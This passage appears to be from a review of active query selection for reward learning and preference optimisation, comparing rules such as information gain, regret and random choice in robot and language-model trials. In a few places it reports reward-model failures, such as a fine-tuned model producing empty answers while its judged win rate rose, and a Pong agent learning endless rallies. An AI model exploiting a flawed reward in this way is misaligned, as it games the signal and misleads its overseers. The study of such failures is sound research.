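The robot shows the user the two paths with the highest score. Because the rule does not calculate whether one answer would change the decision, the priority of a possibility falls gradually as it becomes rarer and never reaches zero. If each camp of reward models counts as one set of weights, the product of probabilities is 0.25 for pair B, 0.02 for pair C and 0.01 for the 1% version of pair C. Pair C would rank ahead of pair B if its regret were 13 times as large as pair B's, and the 1% version would need a regret 25 times as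 large as pair B's.

The ratio has a flaw when two sets of weights have the same best path. Their regret is 1 in each direction, so if both are probable, they can outscore a less probable pair with higher regret. In their driving simulations, where paths have rewards instead of costs, Wilde and colleagues use one minus the ratio, which is zero when the paths are equally good.

Pairs with high regret should also be easy to judge, since the paths differ so much in cost, and the simulations support this. But the cost is computed from features the designer chose beforehand and a sample of possible weights. If no feature measures some kind of damage, that damage doesn't raise a path's cost under any weights, so it gives no basis for selecting the path for a query.

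### Two meanings of risk

Some rules focus on the worst plausible outcomes rather than average harm. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one for robots that learn from demonstrations. The robot samples many reward functions that fit the demonstrations and calculates how much its current behaviour would lose under each. It then chooses queries to reduce a high percentile of these losses, known as the Value-at-Risk.

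The choice of percentile determines which rare failures the score counts. In pair C the loss is 0 under 98 models and 1,000 under the other two, so the 95th percentile is 0 and the 99th is 1,000. A failure with a probability of 0.5% would not affect the 99th percentile either, however severe it was.

Another rule, from *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF* (Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), adapts a measure from finance that divides an investment's average return by its variability. It replaces the return with the size of the training update that a label would cause. "Risk" here means the possibility that the judge gives the answer that leads to a small update, and has nothing to do with harm.

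They apply it to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The model's own probabilities provide an implied score for each answer. If $g$ is the gap between the two implied scores, their basic formula reduces to

$$\frac{1 + e^{g}}{|1 - e^{g}|}$$

This score is about 20 at a gap of 0.1, 1.3 at a gap of 2 and 1.04 at a gap of 4, and it grows without limit as the gap approaches zero. At an exact tie, both labels would cause an update of the same size, so the variability in the denominator is zero. A second version, which weights the two labels by their predicted probabilities, falls even faster as the gap grows, to 0.28 at a gap of 4. Everything else about the two answers cancels out of both formulas, so they rank pairs only by how close they are to a tie.

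Belakaria and colleagues give a sensible reason for avoiding large gaps. If one answer is gibberish, a judge who preferred it would cause a huge update, but no judge will prefer it. The same reasoning lowers the priority of a pair in which the model confidently prefers a dangerous answer.

### Which errors reach the trained system

Whether a wrong ranking changes the system's behaviour depends on how the system uses the scores. So far, the harm has been assumed. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for policy gradient, the main family of reinforcement-learning methods for language models. Policy gradient training makes an answer more likely when its score exceeds the current average, and the effect is stronger for answers the model already gives often.

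Shang and colleagues call a scoring error benign if the wrong score is below the average, because training usually won't make that answer more likely. A high score for a bad answer is harmful because training may settle on that answer. A middling score for a bad answer can also be harmful if the model gives that answer often, because training may stall on it for a long time. Underrating a mediocre answer can therefore be beneficial, because it can keep training from stalling on that answer before reaching the best one.

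They also classify errors on very improbable answers as benign, which seems to imply that rare failures matter little. Their proof is narrower than that. It guarantees similar behaviour with and without the errors if the affected answers start with a total probability of at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest allowed difference in behaviour, $\Delta$ the largest scoring error, $B$ a bound on the size of the answers' features and $T$ the training time. If $\Delta$, $B$ and $T$ are all 1 and $\epsilon$ is 1%, the limit is about one in a million. Doubling the training time lowers it to about one in 24 billion. The proof gives only a sufficient condition, so larger errors may also be benign, but it offers little assurance about long training runs.

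The proof also measures the difference in behaviour by how much probability moves between answers, and rewards are limited to between −1 and 1. A failure that occurs once in a million answers is negligible by that measure, even if each one is a disaster. "Harmful" in this classification means that the average true reward rises more slowly or falls.

Shang and colleagues turn the theory into a test for reward models. Ordinary accuracy counts a ranking as correct if the preferred answer has the highest score. Their harm-aware accuracy also accepts a ranking if every rejected answer scores below the language model's average:

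$$\max(\text{scores of rejected answers}) < \max(\text{score of preferred answer},\ \text{average score})$$

Suppose the average score is 0.5, the preferred answer gets 0.1 and the rejected one gets 0.2. The scores rank the two answers in the wrong order, but both are below average, so training would normally make both rarer. Labels that correct the order would have little effect on what the system learns to do.

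To test the measure, they trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as a stand-in for the truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to probable answers did not consistently help, so errors on improbable answers are probably not the main reason why accuracy predicts improvement poorly.

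The size of the gaps between scores may be part of the explanation. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a language model can improve very slowly even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if that reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce. They built such a reward model by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. It ranked every pair correctly, yet it improved a language model more slowly than less accurate reward models that scored the answers further apart.

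Across the main set of reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, the spread of scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the model's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The deliberately squeezed reward model contributes to that negative correlation. They do not recommend inaccurate rewards, which make the true reward more likely to fall eventually. They also show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal when the system instead generates several answers and outputs the highest-scoring one.

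Labels on clear pairs may therefore be more useful than their predictability suggests. They confirm an order the developer expected, but they also help determine how far apart the scores should be.

### Is regret the right measure?

Several researchers judge preference learning by its worst-case regret, including the team behind *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. For each prompt, they take the true reward of the best answer and subtract the true reward of the answer the system chose. The largest shortfall over all prompts is the measure:

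$$\max_{\text{prompt}} \left[ r^*(\text{best answer}) - r^*(\text{chosen answer}) \right]$$

Zhao and Jun object that guarantees based on the worst prompt are of little use for estimating how many labels an easier problem needs. They also object that the measure leaves out every ranking below the winner, as their example of the misordered runners-up illustrates.

Shang and colleagues' theory supports the second objection. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, and a reward model scores them 1, −1 and 0.8. The reward model ranks the best answer first, so its worst-case regret is zero. But if the language model often gives the third answer, training can stall and leave it giving that terrible answer for a long time.

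That is a reason to consider how the other answers rank as well as which one wins, but it doesn't justify Zhao and Jun's equal weights. Swapping the second and third answers matters here because their true rewards are far apart and the bad one is common, and equal weights reflect neither fact.

Focusing on the worst prompt also has a safety advantage. The maximum counts one disastrous answer in full, while an average over a million prompts would divide its effect by a million. This works only if the reward $r^*$ reflects how bad the answer is.

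### Where estimates of stakes come from

Someone has to supply the harm figures. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit in a score that adds information gain and subtracts expected regret. The designer must decide which unknown to learn about, how to express success and failure as regret, and how much regret to accept for a given amount of information. In one application, a robot surveys a chemical plume so that responders know where to go. The losses from a wrong response are known, and the method reduces the risk of the resulting decisions by up to 39% compared with a simple greedy rule. When nobody can write the losses down, Li and colleagues learn them from preferences.

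Preferences cannot reveal a harm that the judges miss, such as the misplaced decimal point in the painkiller dose. Even when a judge notices the harm, an ordinary comparison records only which answer the judge prefers, so the developer needs other evidence of severity, such as ratings from specialists or records of past incidents.

An error in the harm figure changes the calculated value of a label proportionally. If the estimate of 1,000 for pair C were five times too high, correcting it would still leave the pair in first place. But if the developer missed the danger and entered a harm of 1, the pair would drop to last place. Overestimating harm wastes labels, but the pair still reaches a judge.

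False alarms can nevertheless use much of the budget when serious cases are rare. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is dangerous, and an automatic filter flags 99% of dangerous prompts and 1% of harmless ones. Among a million prompts, it would flag about 10 dangerous ones and 10,000 harmless ones. Labelling flagged prompts at random would find dangerous ones about a hundred times as often as labelling at random from the whole pool, but 999 of every 1,000 labels would still go to harmless prompts.

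These scores also need an accurate estimate of the probability of error. If all the reward models make the same mistake about a pair, value of information and information gain are both zero for that pair, however harmful the mistake. The developer would need a reason from outside those models to doubt them and prioritize the pair.

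## Simulated users and robot studies

To test whether a selection rule works, a researcher needs to know which answers were right. This is unknown for real people, because their preferences are what the system is trying to learn. Much of the evidence therefore comes from simulated users, which are programs that answer comparisons according to a fixed reward function. The researcher can count their wrong answers, calculate regret exactly and easily repeat an experiment hundreds of times.

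Most simulated users make mistakes at the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so they misjudge a pair with a gap of 8 only about three times in 10,000. These experiments therefore assume that a large true difference is always easy to see, which rules out pairs like the two painkiller answers.

### Questions people can answer

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal, which gives its top score to identical options. They used four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a car driving near another car, a robot tossing an object into baskets, and a robot arm reaching among obstacles. They created 100 simulated users with random weights on the features of each task, and used each rule to choose questions from 500,000 random pairs.

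Information gain recovered the users' weights faster than volume removal in all four tasks, whether or not users could answer "about equal". It also led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than random questions did. Volume removal had therefore picked harder questions than random selection would have, and most of information gain's reduction in wrong answers came from avoiding that extra difficulty.

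Fifteen people then tried the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve worked with a real Fetch robot. Each person first ranked the task's features by importance, which helped them answer consistently. They then answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule produced each question.

People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. Volume removal gave them several pairs they could not tell apart. The difference in the number of such pairs was statistically significant in the driving and tossing tasks, but not with the real robot.

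At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, each person watched two behaviours, one based on the weights learned by each rule. On average, they preferred the one from information gain. Volume removal's use of labels on near-ties led to behaviour that people could see was worse. This is stronger evidence than the ease ratings, though it comes from 15 people and two tasks. Bıyık and colleagues left the real robot out of this comparison because calculating its best movements would have taken too long.

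They also worked out when a robot should stop asking. It subtracts a penalty for each question, such as for the user's time, from the information gain, and stops when no question has a result above zero. If the penalty were 0.1 nats per question, a developer following this rule would ask about pair B, with an information gain of 0.33, and stop before pair C, with 0.07, no matter how much harm a reversed preference in pair C would do.

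The simulations could not have exposed this weakness. Bıyık and colleagues scaled every feature to a variance of 1 and gave each user a weight vector of length 1. If the features are uncorrelated, the difference in reward between two random paths has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Most mistakes are of similar size, and nothing in the tasks resembles the thousandfold harm in pair C.

### Learning the weights or the behaviour

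Wilde and colleagues tested their maximum-regret rule against information gain, which they call "Entropy", in 200 runs of ten questions on each of three tasks, with no human participants. They measured how far the learned weights were from the user's true weights (the weight error) and how much worse the resulting path was for that user (the path error, which is their regret ratio minus one).

Information gain and maximum regret tied on the simple driving task, which has four features. Information gain learned the weights more accurately and had a slightly lower path error in the last two rounds, but maximum regret was ahead between the second and eighth rounds.

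Maximum regret did better on the larger tasks. An extended driving task added features such as acceleration and the minimum distance to the other car. After ten questions, information gain had a median path error of about 0.05, with errors of up to 0.2 in its worse runs. With maximum regret, the mean and median path errors were close to zero by the eighth question.

In the third task, a mobile robot crossed a building with 18 areas that the user wanted it to use or avoid. With maximum regret, the robot found the best route in nearly every run after five questions. With information gain, the mean path error was still about 0.15 after eight. The weight estimates were equally poor under both rules, so the robot could find the right route without learning most of the user's preferences.

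Maximum regret has a built-in advantage here, because path error is close to the quantity it tries to reduce. But path error is a sensible measure, since users see the robot's path and not its weights. It also better predicts how the robot will behave elsewhere. Wilde and colleagues made 200 estimates of the weights of each of 40 random users, then compared the errors in the original driving scene with the path errors in five new scenes where the other car started in a different place. Path error in the new scenes had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the original scene and 0.28 with weight error. In the extended task, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

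In the building, neither error predicted performance on a new route. A robot that has learned the penalties along one route has not learned the penalties in areas it had no reason to cross. Low regret on the training tasks therefore gives little assurance about a danger that appears only in other tasks.

The maximum-regret questions were also easier. On the simple driving task, simulated users had an average probability of 0.94 of answering them correctly, compared with 0.84 for the information-gain questions, which is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. If all the pairs chosen by a rule had the same gap, these averages would correspond to gaps of about 2.8 and 1.7. The difference in probability narrowed to 0.96 against 0.92 on the extended task and disappeared in the building, where both rules reached 0.99.

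Even the maximum-regret questions became harder to answer in some later rounds of the simple task. Wilde and colleagues suggest that learning was almost complete by then, so the remaining candidate paths were very similar. Near-ties at that stage are a sign that the robot could stop asking questions.

The driving tasks are a poor test of whether a rule finds dangerous errors, even though they involve a possible collision. In the simple version, every feature is an average over the whole path, so a drive with one near-collision can have the same average distance from the other car as a drive that keeps a moderate distance throughout. The users' weights are also random, so a crash counts as harm only for users whose weights penalise it. Wilde and colleagues note that the random weights also make some users want the car not to follow the road.

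In *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments*, Jamieson, How and Girdhar (2020) found a similar difference between learning a reward and acting on it. They simulated an exploring robot, such as an underwater vehicle, that takes far more pictures than it can send home. A scientist labels each picture it sends as interesting or not, rather than comparing pictures. Their regret rule, a form of value of information, chooses the picture whose label should most improve the robot's route.

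Jamieson and colleagues ran 69,120 simulations on artificial maps and a map made from an expert-labelled image of a coral reef. At every transmission rate, the robot collected at least as much reward with the regret rule as with information gain, random choice or sending pictures at regular intervals. The regret rule's largest lead over the next-best rule was 17%. The lead shrank when the robot could send almost every picture, or so few that it barely learned anything.

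Information gain still gave a more accurate estimate of what the scientist found interesting. Jamieson and colleagues conclude that it suits learning before a mission, while the regret rule suits questions asked during one. A reward model for a language model has to guide training on a huge variety of prompts, which is closer to learning before a mission. The study doesn't test unequal stakes either, since every interesting picture adds one unit of reward.

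### Selection against random choice

A developer who doubts a selection rule can choose pairs at random instead. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared random choice with selection by disagreement and found that selection by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks. Their system considered ten times as many pairs of clips as it would show to the judge and selected those on which its three reward models disagreed most. For the comparison, they replaced this step with random choice and left the rest of the system unchanged. They used 700 simulated labels for each robotics task and usually 5,500 for each Atari game.

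In another of their tests, all the labels came from the start of training, and the system learned only part of the true reward. Those labels couldn't correct mistakes that appeared only as its behaviour changed. In the game of Pong, for example, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

In some of the Atari games Christiano and colleagues used, many pairs of short clips earned no points, so the simulated judge called them equal. They write that these ties still gave the reward model significant information, provided they were not too common. An "equal" label directly indicates that the two scores should match. If the judge had to pick one of the clips, its choice would be random, and it would take many such choices to establish that the scores are close.

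Later results also depend on the conditions. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that choosing queries by reward-model disagreement beat choosing them at random on a simulated running robot, whether training began with 25, 50 or 100 labels. The advantage was largest with 50, probably because 25 labels were too few for the models to estimate their disagreement, while 100 were enough to train a good reward model without selecting queries.

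*LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning from several teachers with different preferences, compares choosing clips at random with an entropy-based rule that picks them from a pool ten times as large. The entropy rule did modestly better, but the amount of behaviour shown in each question mattered much more than which clips the system chose.

The broadest and most recent of these comparisons, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), tested information gain, disagreement and predictive entropy on twelve simulated tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. After eight starting labels, each rule chose 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs. The simulated users gave the wrong answer to roughly 5% to 15% of pairs.

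They combined each rule with five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Their own method tracks uncertainty along only 200 directions in which the network's parameters can vary, so it updates quickly after each label. The table shows how much better information gain scored than random questions under each method. The score is the average log probability that the reward model gave to the correct label on unseen pairs, averaged over the course of learning.

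| How the method estimates uncertainty | Gain over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Bell-shaped approximation around one network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Zhou and Biyik's 200 directions | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Randomly switching off parts of one network | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Information gain was the only rule that did at least about as well as random choice with all five methods for estimating uncertainty. Disagreement came second overall and predictive entropy last. With either of those rules, the two best methods did no better than with random questions. This ranking agrees with the theory, since predictive entropy is the rule that cannot distinguish a near-tie from a preference that hasn't been learned yet.

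However, the choice of rule mattered less than the choice of method. With information gain, Zhou and Biyik's method scored 0.05 higher than the five separate networks, and selecting questions rather than asking random ones accounted for only about 0.01 of its score. Their method with random questions would therefore still beat the five networks with selected questions by about 0.04.

The advantage of selection also disappeared when Zhou and Biyik used crowdsourced preference labels from real people. None of the five methods did better with selected questions than with random ones. They suspect that the annotators wanted different things, which a model of a single user cannot represent. This explanation is plausible, and a developer who employs many judges normally faces the same disagreement.

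Their measure of success would barely change in response to a rare, serious error. They tested each reward model on 3,000 pairs. Suppose three of these pairs involved a dangerous failure, and the reward model gave the correct answer in each a probability of 2% instead of 98%. The average score would fall by only 0.004, less than half the 0.01 difference they could not distinguish from chance.

### Danger outside the training environment

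*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) does include a danger in one of its tasks. An agent moves around a square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. In training, the agent starts at the lower left and rarely comes near the trap. In the test, it starts at the upper right and has to get around the trap to reach the goal.

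Their system doesn't wait for the agent to do something dangerous. It makes up hypothetical paths and asks a simulated user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Reddy and colleagues say that comparisons could be used instead. They would have liked to choose paths by value of information, but calculating how every label would change the agent's later behaviour was impractical. They used four simpler rules, each of which produces one path per round:

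- The path on which the reward models disagree most.
- The path with the highest predicted reward, to expose bad behaviour that the reward model overrates.
- The path with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe behaviour.
- The path that differs most from those already labelled.

The highest-reward rule targets the errors most likely to mislead later training, including those that all the reward models share. Reddy and colleagues found the lowest-reward rule helpful because the training data otherwise contained too few unsafe examples. They don't regard it as an approximation to value of information, and its labels may seem wasteful because it often selects behaviour that the reward model already scores as bad. They also found novelty useful, since disagreement between the reward models is a poor guide to uncertainty early in training.

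With all four rules together, the reward model recognised every unsafe state in the test data, and the agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared this with two systems whose queries covered only paths the agent had taken in training. In one, the agent chose paths to maximise reward under the current reward model, much as in Christiano and colleagues' system. In the other, it moved at random. Neither system learned to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time. Their reward models wrongly rated continuing past the goal, up and to the right, as good.

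Most of this difference probably comes from the candidate pool, not the four rules. When Reddy and colleagues picked random positions from the whole square, including the trap, the reward model also learned, though it needed more labels. The rules mattered more in a car-racing game, where they led to clearly better driving than random hypothetical paths did. Because these comparisons used all four rules together, we can't credit the perfect safety record to the search for unsafe behaviour alone.

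Reddy and colleagues point out a drawback of asking about invented behaviour, which is that people may find strange, unrealistic situations difficult to interpret and label. In the racing game, the best results came from using only realistic paths. In the square, the system had to be free to propose positions the agent could not reach in training, but Reddy and colleagues had deliberately designed the task that way.

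They also suggest that the questions on which the reward models disagree most can help a user decide when to stop. If the user finds these questions easy, the system still has something to learn, but if they seem ambiguous, the remaining uncertainty may be label noise and it may be time to stop.

The trap is easy to find because it covers a fixed part of a small map and the simulated user always recognises it. Dangerous behaviour in a language model may depend on an unusual prompt, and a judge may miss it. A system that generates its own queries is also limited by what it can generate. In a test with handwritten digits, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9. The system could learn 0 to 4 from images it generated itself because Reddy and colleagues had trained the image generator on all ten digits.

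## Language-model trials of selection rules at equal label budgets

A robot's path has a few measurable features, but nobody can list in advance everything that makes one written answer better than another. Researchers have therefore tested selection rules directly on language models, giving each rule the same number of labels, training on those labels and comparing the results. The results conflict on which rule is best and on whether any rule reliably beats random choice. In most of the trials, a model replaces the human judge.

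### One pair from thirty answers

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers from thirty open-weight language models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, to about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, a selection rule chose one of the 435 possible pairs of answers. Qwen 3 235B, one of the thirty models, judged the pair by grading both answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average won. Twenty small networks on top of an existing reward model estimated each answer's score and uncertainty, and learned from the new labels after every 64 prompts.

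They compared random choice with five active rules:

- InfoMax picks the pair with the widest range of plausible win probabilities.
- DTS (double Thompson sampling) draws a random score for each answer from its plausible range and takes the best answer, then draws again to find a second one.
- MaxMinLCB picks the answer with the best worst-case chance against every other answer, and pairs it with its most threatening rival.
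- DRTS, a reversed form of DTS, takes the best answer from one random draw and the worst from another.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer has the highest plausible chance of beating the other.

DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on finding the best option by comparing options two at a time. Melikidze and colleagues designed DRTS and DeltaUCB to find pairs with a large difference in quality.

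They used each set of labels to train a new reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of how well reward models recognise good answers. They also used each set to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model, and averaged its scores on four tests covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general preference. The table shows the gains over the starting model, and the last column gives the average difference between the judge's grades for the two answers in a pair.

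| Rule | Gain, fine-tuned model | Gain, reward model | Difference in grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 | 0.96 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 | 0.51 |
| DTS | 0.023 | 0.224 | 0.27 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.230 | 0.18 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 | 2.78 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 2.59 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference in score as real if it is at least 0.008 for the fine-tuned model or 0.02 for the reward model. By that standard, DTS and MaxMinLCB did worse than random choice on both scores, and DRTS and DeltaUCB did better on both. InfoMax did worse than random choice on the fine-tuned model's score, but its reward model scored 0.019 higher, just below the 0.02 threshold.

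The last column is direct evidence that some active rules choose near-ties. MaxMinLCB's pairs were about five times as close as random ones. Most also look trivial by this judge's grades, which averaged 4.86 for the winners and 4.68 for the losers. A rule designed to find the best answer will naturally end up comparing two excellent ones.

InfoMax chose closer pairs for a different reason. If the reward gap is uncertain by 1 in either direction, the win probability could be anywhere from 27% to 73% around a gap of 0, but only from 95% to 99% around a gap of 4. A near-tie therefore gets a much higher score for the same uncertainty about the gap. InfoMax also favoured small, older models, whose answers varied unpredictably in quality, so its pairs had lower grades than those of the other rules that chose close pairs.

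### How firm the large-gap advantage is

The gains from DRTS and DeltaUCB depend on how a developer uses the labels. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 labels on pairs chosen by these rules produced a better model than 60,000 labels on random pairs. Both rules still beat random choice when AlpacaEval 2, the preference test on which scores rose most, was excluded. The average gain was then 0.083 for DRTS, 0.067 for DeltaUCB and 0.036 for random choice. Both rules also beat random choice after fine-tuning on three other collections of prompts, while InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB did worse than random choice on all three.

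The reward-model result is weaker. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gain was 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, hardly different from the 0.278 for random choice in the main table. The fine-tuning gains held up better in these runs, at 0.114 and 0.101. The researchers also tuned each active rule's settings on the benchmarks they used to compare the rules, so the main table probably overstates the active rules' performance. This makes the poor results of DTS and MaxMinLCB more convincing, since both rules had the benefit of tuning.

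The training method matters as well. Melikidze and colleagues tried two alternatives to DPO, called IPO and SimPO, with these gains for the fine-tuned model:

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| DTS | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |

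With SimPO, DRTS beat random choice by 0.015, about as much as SimPO results varied between seeds. With IPO, DTS did as well as random choice even though its pairs were close, so near-ties don't always ruin fine-tuning. The worst result came from InfoMax with IPO, which cut the model's score on grade-school mathematics from 0.758 to 0.001.

### Near-ties in Anthropic's preference data

Two other trials seem to support opposite conclusions about near-ties. Both used prompts from Anthropic's public dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants.

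Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules. Their pool contained ten answers to each of 40,000 prompts, written by one of three open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, a rule selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates. Existing reward models provided both the labels and the ground truth. The new reward model was then tested on ranking 500 answers to each test prompt and picking the best one.

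Two versions of D-optimal design, which multiplies label noise by uncertainty about the gap, beat six other rules on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness data. The six included predictive entropy, maximum difference and a batch form of information gain. D-optimal design's results also varied less across five repetitions, and it did better with small batches and frequent retraining.

Shen and colleagues also let the rules select pairs of answers to different prompts. This helped every rule, predictive entropy most of all, probably because nearly equal scores for answers to different prompts more often come from large differences that cancel out, which makes the labels more informative.

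Zhao and Jun used pairs that people had already labelled. They trained only a linear layer on features from a fixed 2-billion-parameter language model, adding 50 labels at a time. They measured how often the reward model agreed with the human label on unseen pairs, averaged over 50 runs. Their rule, which subtracts the estimated gap from the width of its confidence interval, consistently beat random choice, D-optimal design, a rule that uses only the width, and a rule that always picks the smallest estimated gap.

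The best-performing rule, Zhao and Jun's, does not select on near-ties alone. Picking pairs with the smallest estimated gap did poorly at first and only later almost caught up with it. D-optimal design started well but improved little towards the end. Early estimates of the gap are poor, so a pair that looks close may not be. Later, the pairs that still look close are more often ones the reward model could rank wrongly.

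Zhao and Jun's artificial test shows how pure near-tie selection can fail. It used 60 easy pairs, on which a judge would choose the better answer 65% to 73% of the time, and 40 hard pairs, on which the figure was 51% to 52%. The hard pairs all differed from the easy ones in much the same way. The pure near-tie rule concentrated on the hard pairs, so its labels gave too little information about the features that decided many of the easy ones. After 20,000 labels, it had settled far fewer pairs than any other rule. A pair counted as settled when the estimated gap exceeded the model's estimate of its uncertainty, even if the model ranked the two answers wrongly.

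The two trials conflict less than they seem to. Shen and colleagues did not test Zhao and Jun's rule, and in both trials D-optimal design beat pure near-tie selection while labels were few. The trials also used different measures. Accuracy on pairs counts an error on a near-tie as much as any other error. When Zhao and Jun instead had their reward models pick the best of eight new answers, their rule still beat all five alternatives on average, but its lead over D-optimal design was smaller, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

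### Random choice as the rival

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection on language models that were learning from their own answers. They fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction prompts. The judge was either one of several reward models or one of three versions of GPT-5. Each run used 10,000 examples and the same amount of training, and most settings had three runs with different seeds.

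The active rule first selects the prompts on which the model is least sure what to write, and then the pairs with the largest gap between the implied rewards of the two answers. The trial therefore tests clear pairs from uncertain prompts and provides no evidence about near-tie selection.

The main outcome was the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. The active rule had no consistent advantage. Across the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, random choice had the higher average win rate in 17, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Each cycle of selection and training also took 20.2 times as long with the active rule, 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time is hard to justify when a reward model labels pairs almost for free, but it might be acceptable if each label required an hour of a doctor's time.

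Oh and colleagues also checked whether the trained models could still answer ordinary benchmark questions. On the harmlessness task, when pairs were chosen at random, the smallest Gemma model lost an average of 9.6 percentage points of accuracy with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, its accuracy barely changed. A Llama model also lost accuracy with random pairs under one of these judges. The large spread between runs suggests that a few complete collapses, rather than a general decline, caused most of these losses.

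This protection wasn't reliable. On general instruction prompts, active selection and random choice each had average losses of more than nine points in three of the nine settings. Across all 27 combinations, random choice had losses that large in six and active selection in three. If each of these losses reflects one bad run out of three, the two methods differ by only three runs.

### Earlier claims of large savings

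Two papers from 2024 contributed to the optimism about active selection. One of them, *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024), reported that its selection rule, BAL-PM, matched random choice with 33% fewer labels on summaries of Reddit posts and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles. BAL-PM selected from a pool of about 93,000 human-labeled pairs of Reddit summaries. The news articles were used only to test how well the reward model transferred to a different kind of text.

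BAL-PM adds a reward for variety to information gain. Selecting by information gain alone did no better than random choice on the Reddit data. That method scores each pair separately, so a batch can fill up with pairs that would teach the model the same thing. Only about 70% of the prompts in its batches were distinct, compared with nearly 100% for BAL-PM during most of training. The pool had only about 14,000 different prompts, which made repetition easy. Much of BAL-PM's reduction in labels may therefore come from avoiding duplicates, which a developer could also do by sampling each prompt once.

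*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* introduced APO, which selects the prompt and pair with the greatest uncertainty about the gap. The paper reported significant improvements over random choice with GPT-2 on film reviews and with a 2-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data. APO's rule is the width-only rule that did worse than Zhao and Jun's on Anthropic's data. A developer can't infer much from either of the 2024 savings about what to expect from a current model with a varied pool.

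### Why the results conflict

The outcome measure explains much of the disagreement. In the trial by Melikidze and colleagues, one method always paired an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, and assumed the larger model's answer was better. This method produced the best fine-tuned model, with a gain of 0.137, but by far the worst reward model, with a gain of 0.100. DPO fine-tuning benefited from a strong contrast, even though it was always the same kind of contrast. A reward model has to score many kinds of answers, and random pairs include more of them. This also helps explain why maximum difference did worse than D-optimal design in the reward-model tests of Shen and colleagues, although large gaps worked well for fine-tuning.

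How useful a label on a near-tie is depends on the judge. Human judges often disagree, with agreement rates of 60% to 75% in the kind of data that Melo and colleagues used. A model can be far more consistent. Melikidze and colleagues used a model judge whose fractional grades were calculated from the probabilities it assigned to each whole number, so no pairs tied. In a test on the same prompts, 14.7% of pairs would have tied with whole-number grades. The judge could therefore separate pairs that differed by a small fraction of a grade, but its consistency on those pairs doesn't mean a person would see any difference.

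Using the same judge to label pairs and define success also hides the judge's mistakes. Shen and colleagues treated their reward models' scores as the truth, so the models could not be wrong about the pairs they labelled. Oh and colleagues used a reward model from a project on safe training as one of their judges. In a run with that judge, the smallest Gemma model's answers became shorter until, by step 500, all 16 in a sample were empty, while the model's win rate rose from 50% to over 70%.

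The pool limits what any rule can achieve. Oh and colleagues' active rule and DRTS both select for large gaps, but only DRTS gave a clear benefit. Oh and colleagues' pairs came from a single small model answering the same prompt, so even the widest gap may have been modest. DRTS could choose between answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and one more than a thousand times as large. DRTS also estimated the gap with an existing reward model that had strong benchmark results, whereas Oh and colleagues' rule used the model being trained.

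### Rare and severe failures

None of these trials reports whether a selection rule found or missed rare, serious failures. They also give little detail about the pairs that the rules selected:

| Trial | Evidence about the selected pairs | Closest result on serious failures |
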